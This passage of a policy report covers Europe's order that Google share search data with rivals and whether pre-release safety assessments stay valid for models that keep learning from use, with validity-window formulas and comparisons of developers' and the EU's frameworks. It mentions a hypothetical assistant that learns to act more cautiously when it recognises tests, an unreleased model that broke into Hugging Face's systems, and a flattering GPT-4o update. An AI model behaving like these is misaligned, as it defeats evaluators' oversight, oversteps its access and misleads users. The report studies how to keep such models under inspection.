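| Which AI companies qualify | Those with a plan to compete in or with search | Those whose chatbots search the web, with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU |
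| How often they get user data | At least twice | Continuously, at least seven days after each search, for up to five years |
| Training general-purpose AI models | The data-sharing terms contain no explicit ban | Forbidden |
| Price | Marginal cost | The extra cost of sharing, plus a limited return on capital |

Two deliveries would help a competitor learn how people phrase requests and which pages they usually want, but the data would be out of date for news. A continuous supply is much closer to what Google learns from its own users, although privacy rules remove much of the data. Google has to strip out identities and exact times, and drop queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long. It can include a search only if at least 1,000 users share the same location, device type and language. Recipients also can't see which searches came from the same person. Individual users' search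 histories seem to have made clicks more useful at Yahoo, so competitors will probably get less value than Google does from the same clicks.

Google took the Commission to court on September 29 and asked it to suspend the order, citing risks to privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The search engine DuckDuckGo, one of the order's intended beneficiaries, wants to know who will check the figures that Google supplies about its costs and filters, according to Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026). Recipients of the data have to pass outside audits, but no outside auditor checks Google's figures. The costs determine the price of the data, and the filters determine how many rare queries remain in it.

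### Search logs and agent sessions

The Commission explicitly allows chatbot companies to use Google's data to find better web pages before their models answer a question. This should help with questions about local or recent events, but it wouldn't teach a model to repair a program or handle an insurance claim.

A click on a search result shows which of several public pages someone preferred. Any search engine can link to that page, so a competitor can use this information directly. An agent's session records a long series of actions by one model, often in private files, and what the user then did with the result. Part of what developers can learn from it is how to correct that model's habits. The Frozen Lake experiment suggested that such lessons may be less useful for a competitor's model.

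Agent sessions would also be much harder to anonymise. Europe's method for search data separates each query from the same person's other queries and drops the longest ones. If a regulator applied it to agents, the remaining data would be of little use for training, because the method would remove many of the detailed instructions that professionals write and break the link between an action and its eventual result.

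Neither order obliges AI developers other than Google to share what they learn from use. The American order is a remedy for Google's unlawful conduct in search, and the European one applies to Google because the Commission designated its search engine under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's basic principle is that Google should share the data it collects and uses to improve its own service. If a future law applied that principle to AI developers, it could cover consumer chats but not business sessions that contracts exclude from training. To share what is learned in those sessions, a regulator would have to deal with the business customers themselves.

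## Whether safety assessments made before release stay valid

A safety assessment made before release stays valid until the model has changed by more than the safety margin its developer allowed. That may take more than a year for a model with fixed weights, but a model that learns from its users could exceed the same margin much sooner. Its developer might not notice, because each update can be too small for a test to detect.

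Testers assume that users will get the model they tested. This can stop being true if people build better tools and prompts around the same weights, the developer releases an updated version, or the weights keep changing as the model learns from use.

### Better tools and new versions

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much a finished model can gain from techniques such as web browsing, better prompts and running several copies together. Suppose a model took computation $C$ to train, and that matching its improved performance without the technique would take $C'$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

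$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Another technique generates 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and has a second model pick the best. It improved results as much as increasing training computation more than 26-fold would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce. Testers with little computation available could easily miss an ability that only appears when that much is used.

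Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied to only one kind of task. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, so testers see more of the benefit than they did in 2023. But large further gains are still possible, as OpenAI showed when it got 18 months of progress from the pretrained model behind GPT-4o.

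The 2023 study suggested a "safety buffer", introducing protections before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. Companies and regulators have since adopted versions of this idea. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what it may do in real use.

Updated versions are easier to assess in principle, because the developer again has a fixed model and can repeat the tests. But it is hard to decide which updates need a full assessment. The repeated tests can also miss a problem, as they did with the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

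### When the tested model no longer exists

Fazl Barez made the case that learning from use breaks current evaluations in the January 2026 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Barez imagines CodeBot, a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Within six months, the test results could be wrong for any of these reasons:

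- **New capabilities:** CodeBot works with security researchers on legitimate tasks and learns how to exploit software flaws.
- **Fewer refusals:** Many people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. A model that learns from users' satisfaction therefore refuses less often, including when the request is harmful.
- **Different behaviour in tests:** CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and becomes more cautious when it sees them.

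All of this can happen without an attacker. CodeBot is hypothetical, but related failures have already happened. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. During live training, Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

Later training can overwrite safety training because nothing in the network separates it from everything else the model learns. Safety training normally comes near the end of training, so little can overwrite it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training loses this advantage if the model keeps learning after release.

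Barez proposes limiting how far a model may drift from its tested version and evaluating it again if it exceeds that limit. Developers would also log what the model learned, keep the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, and let regulators monitor its behaviour continuously. Safety reports would state how long their results should remain valid. Barez acknowledges that nobody has fully developed these ideas.

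Testing more often creates another problem, because the model may learn from the tests. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other independent experts drafted, commits signatories not to train on outside evaluators' test sessions without permission. To keep that commitment, a developer that trains on live use has to know which sessions are tests. But evaluators may want to look like ordinary users so that the model can't recognise them. They would need a way to identify their sessions to the developer's training system without revealing them to the model.

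### Testing the learning process

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) argues that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update, especially if it learns separately for each user. The paper suggests testing how the system learns instead. Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long periods of simulated use, pausing regularly to measure their abilities and behaviour. They would then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy's abilities and behaviour will change.

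This could reveal common kinds of drift before they affect customers, but safe results in simulation wouldn't prove that every deployed copy will stay safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour, and that a rare series of inputs could push a system into a state that no simulation reached. The SLIFT study's comparison of feedback also showed that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

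Their more practical suggestions are to limit how much a system can learn before its next check, and to pause or reverse learning when a monitor detects trouble. Reversal partly answers Barez's concern that nobody can reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. A developer that keeps old checkpoints can restore one from before the lesson, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Restoring it also discards everything useful the model has learned since, so the longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more useful learning is lost.

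### How long an assessment lasts

The validity window is the time after a test during which its conclusion should still hold. If $M$ is the safety margin and $g$ is how fast the model's capability grows after testing, the window is

$$W = \frac{M}{g}.$$

The margin is the distance between the capability that testers measured and the level at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. If we measure capability in effective compute, which grows by multiplication, the formula becomes

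$$W = \frac{\log m}{\log G},$$

where $m$ is the margin as a multiple of the tested level and $G$ is the growth factor per year.

Suppose a model would need six times its current effective compute to become dangerous, and better tools and prompts add a factor of three each year. The safety assessment then stays valid for about 20 months. If learning from use adds another factor of three each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the assessment stays valid for only about ten months. If somebody then releases a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the model needs only another factor of 1.2 to become dangerous, which takes about a month. A tool with a gain of 20 would make the assessment invalid immediately.

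These growth rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to estimate. Anthropic's original safety policy included a sixfold buffer, but in 2024 Anthropic reported that its methods couldn't predict capabilities confidently enough to establish one. Each risk also needs its own margin and growth rate, because a single window for the whole model could mislead. For example, a coding assistant might learn a lot about hacking from its users and nothing about biological weapons.

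Even so, the formula helps in choosing how often to inspect a model. If inspections are quarterly and each takes a month, the latest results can describe the model as it was up to four months earlier, so the margin has to cover four months of growth.

| Inspections | Longest time the results must cover | Margin needed if growth is tenfold a year | Margin needed if growth is a hundredfold a year |
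|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 2 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Quarterly | 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Every six months | 7 months | 3.8 times | 15 times |

A sixfold margin would be enough in every case except hundredfold growth with inspections every six months. A sudden jump in a dangerous skill could still exceed the margin between inspections on any of these schedules.

### What 432 checkpoints can hide

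Cursor can release a new checkpoint every five hours. A developer that kept up that pace would release 432 checkpoints between quarterly inspections. Cursor's tests on each new version protect well against a sudden failure, such as an update that makes the model much worse at writing working code.

Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that figure by 0.01 percentage points. After 432 updates it refuses only 94.7%, so it complies with about five times as many harmful requests as before. If the developer tests each checkpoint on 1,000 new requests, two consecutive results will typically differ by almost half a percentage point by chance alone, so every checkpoint could look as safe as the one before it.

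The developer would do better to compare each checkpoint with the version that passed the full assessment than to investigate every drop of half a point. Those investigations would include dozens of false alarms a quarter, even if the model hadn't changed. In this example, the difference would stand out from the noise after about a month, or sooner if the developer pooled the results of many small tests.

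Even that comparison works only for behaviour the developer measures. Regression tests detect declines, so a model that has become better at breaking into computers may pass them all. Cursor stopped the decline in Composer's edits because it was already monitoring how often the model made them. A developer that reuses the same test questions for hundreds of checkpoints also risks choosing versions that do well only on those questions.

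Thorough assessments take much longer than five hours. In 2024, Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work, after one round finished three days late. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took 11 weeks. A five-hour cycle would produce about 370 checkpoints in that time. Quick tests on every version therefore complement occasional deep ones, and can show when a deep one is due.

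Per-customer learning makes inspection even harder, because testing the shared model reveals little about how each customer's version has changed. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) imagines an insurance agent whose model starts out treating clients fairly but learns to discriminate through use. The agent caused the change unintentionally and probably lacks the expertise to detect it, while the developer, who has that expertise, may never see that version. Monitoring every version could help but would expose customers' private work.

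Wilf-Townsend adds that learning from use would weaken rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A model could start below that threshold and gain dangerous abilities later.

### What triggers a new assessment

Current frameworks already involve more than a single test before release. Under the EU's Code, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer must update its safety report if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Possible reasons include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the full assessment before releasing the change.

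Signatories also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to a model they have already assessed. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at chosen points, which can depend on time or the number of users. Their safety margins must account for improvements after testing.

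The Code therefore covers much of what a validity window requires, but it doesn't settle how to treat hundreds of tiny updates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the full process applies before a "significant update". Each five-hour update may be too small to count as significant, and a full assessment before every one would make live training impossible. The sensible reading is to measure change from the last full assessment, so that small updates eventually add up to a significant one. A regulator could make this explicit by limiting the total change allowed between full assessments.

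Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regular reporting. The company publishes a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, rather than with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models it uses only internally, it publishes this analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

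Assessing models on a fixed schedule suits a model that changes continuously. The separate analysis for public models may not work as well, because a new release triggers it, and a model that improves slowly in use might never count as a new release. Anthropic also decides for itself what is significant.

At OpenAI, the main trigger is a capability threshold. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". The company's newer governance framework adds a commitment to record the foreseeable conditions under which the case for a model's safety might fail. For a model that learns from use, one such condition could be that it has learned more than a set amount since its last test.

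However, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The company had concluded that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent that break-in.

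Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models whenever effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three-month condition would suit learning from deployment better, since a model can learn a lot from its users with little additional compute.

### Regular inspections and the case against fixing rules now

In the August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that if a model updates every day, checking it between training and deployment will no longer be meaningful. If governments want to evaluate developers, Patel would prefer monthly or quarterly risk inspections. Patel also concludes that governments shouldn't lock in a safety regime yet, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year and early rules could entrench the wrong approach.

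Patel is right about inspections, and competition to release models early would strengthen the case for them by leaving less time for testing beforehand. The argument against making rules now is weaker, because it applies to a law that requires one test before release and nothing afterwards. The EU's Code already includes repeat assessments, monitoring after release and updates triggered by change. A requirement for quarterly inspections would itself be a rule, and it too could become outdated if models started changing faster.

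A law could require developers to show that their safety margin will last until the next inspection is complete, without fixing the interval between inspections. A developer whose model changes slowly might then need two inspections a year, while one whose model learns quickly would need more or would have to slow its updates. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might also control how developers let their models change. Both approaches would require better measurements of drift than developers have now.

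The rules also need a way to change. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the EU's Code recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance in between. Companies can change their own policies faster, as Anthropic did when it issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But a company can also weaken its policy quickly, which is one reason to put basic requirements into law.

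Inspectors would also need some control over which versions they test. If a developer knew the inspection date in advance, it could pause learning or prepare an unusually cautious checkpoint. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing versions from the developer's records, including some that users were using weeks earlier.

### Continuing access for outside evaluators

Outsiders could also examine a model between inspections, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* provides for a form of this. Signatories give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions on the market, to any reasoning those versions write out before answering, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Signatories don't have to do this for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to one they have already assessed.

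With this access, evaluators could repeat tests every week and notice a learning model's drift before the next full assessment. But the access doesn't include training records, so they might not be able to tell which user data had caused the change. It also covers only those on the market, not unreleased models like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a risk report with few or no redactions and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It commits to this review at least when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers could expose weak reasoning about how long an assessment will stay valid, but they can't learn from the report how the model has changed since it was written.

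Even evaluators with continuous access couldn't thoroughly assess 432 checkpoints a quarter themselves. They would have to rely on the developer's automated tests for most checkpoints, so much of their value would come from checking that those tests measure the right things and compare each checkpoint with the right baseline.
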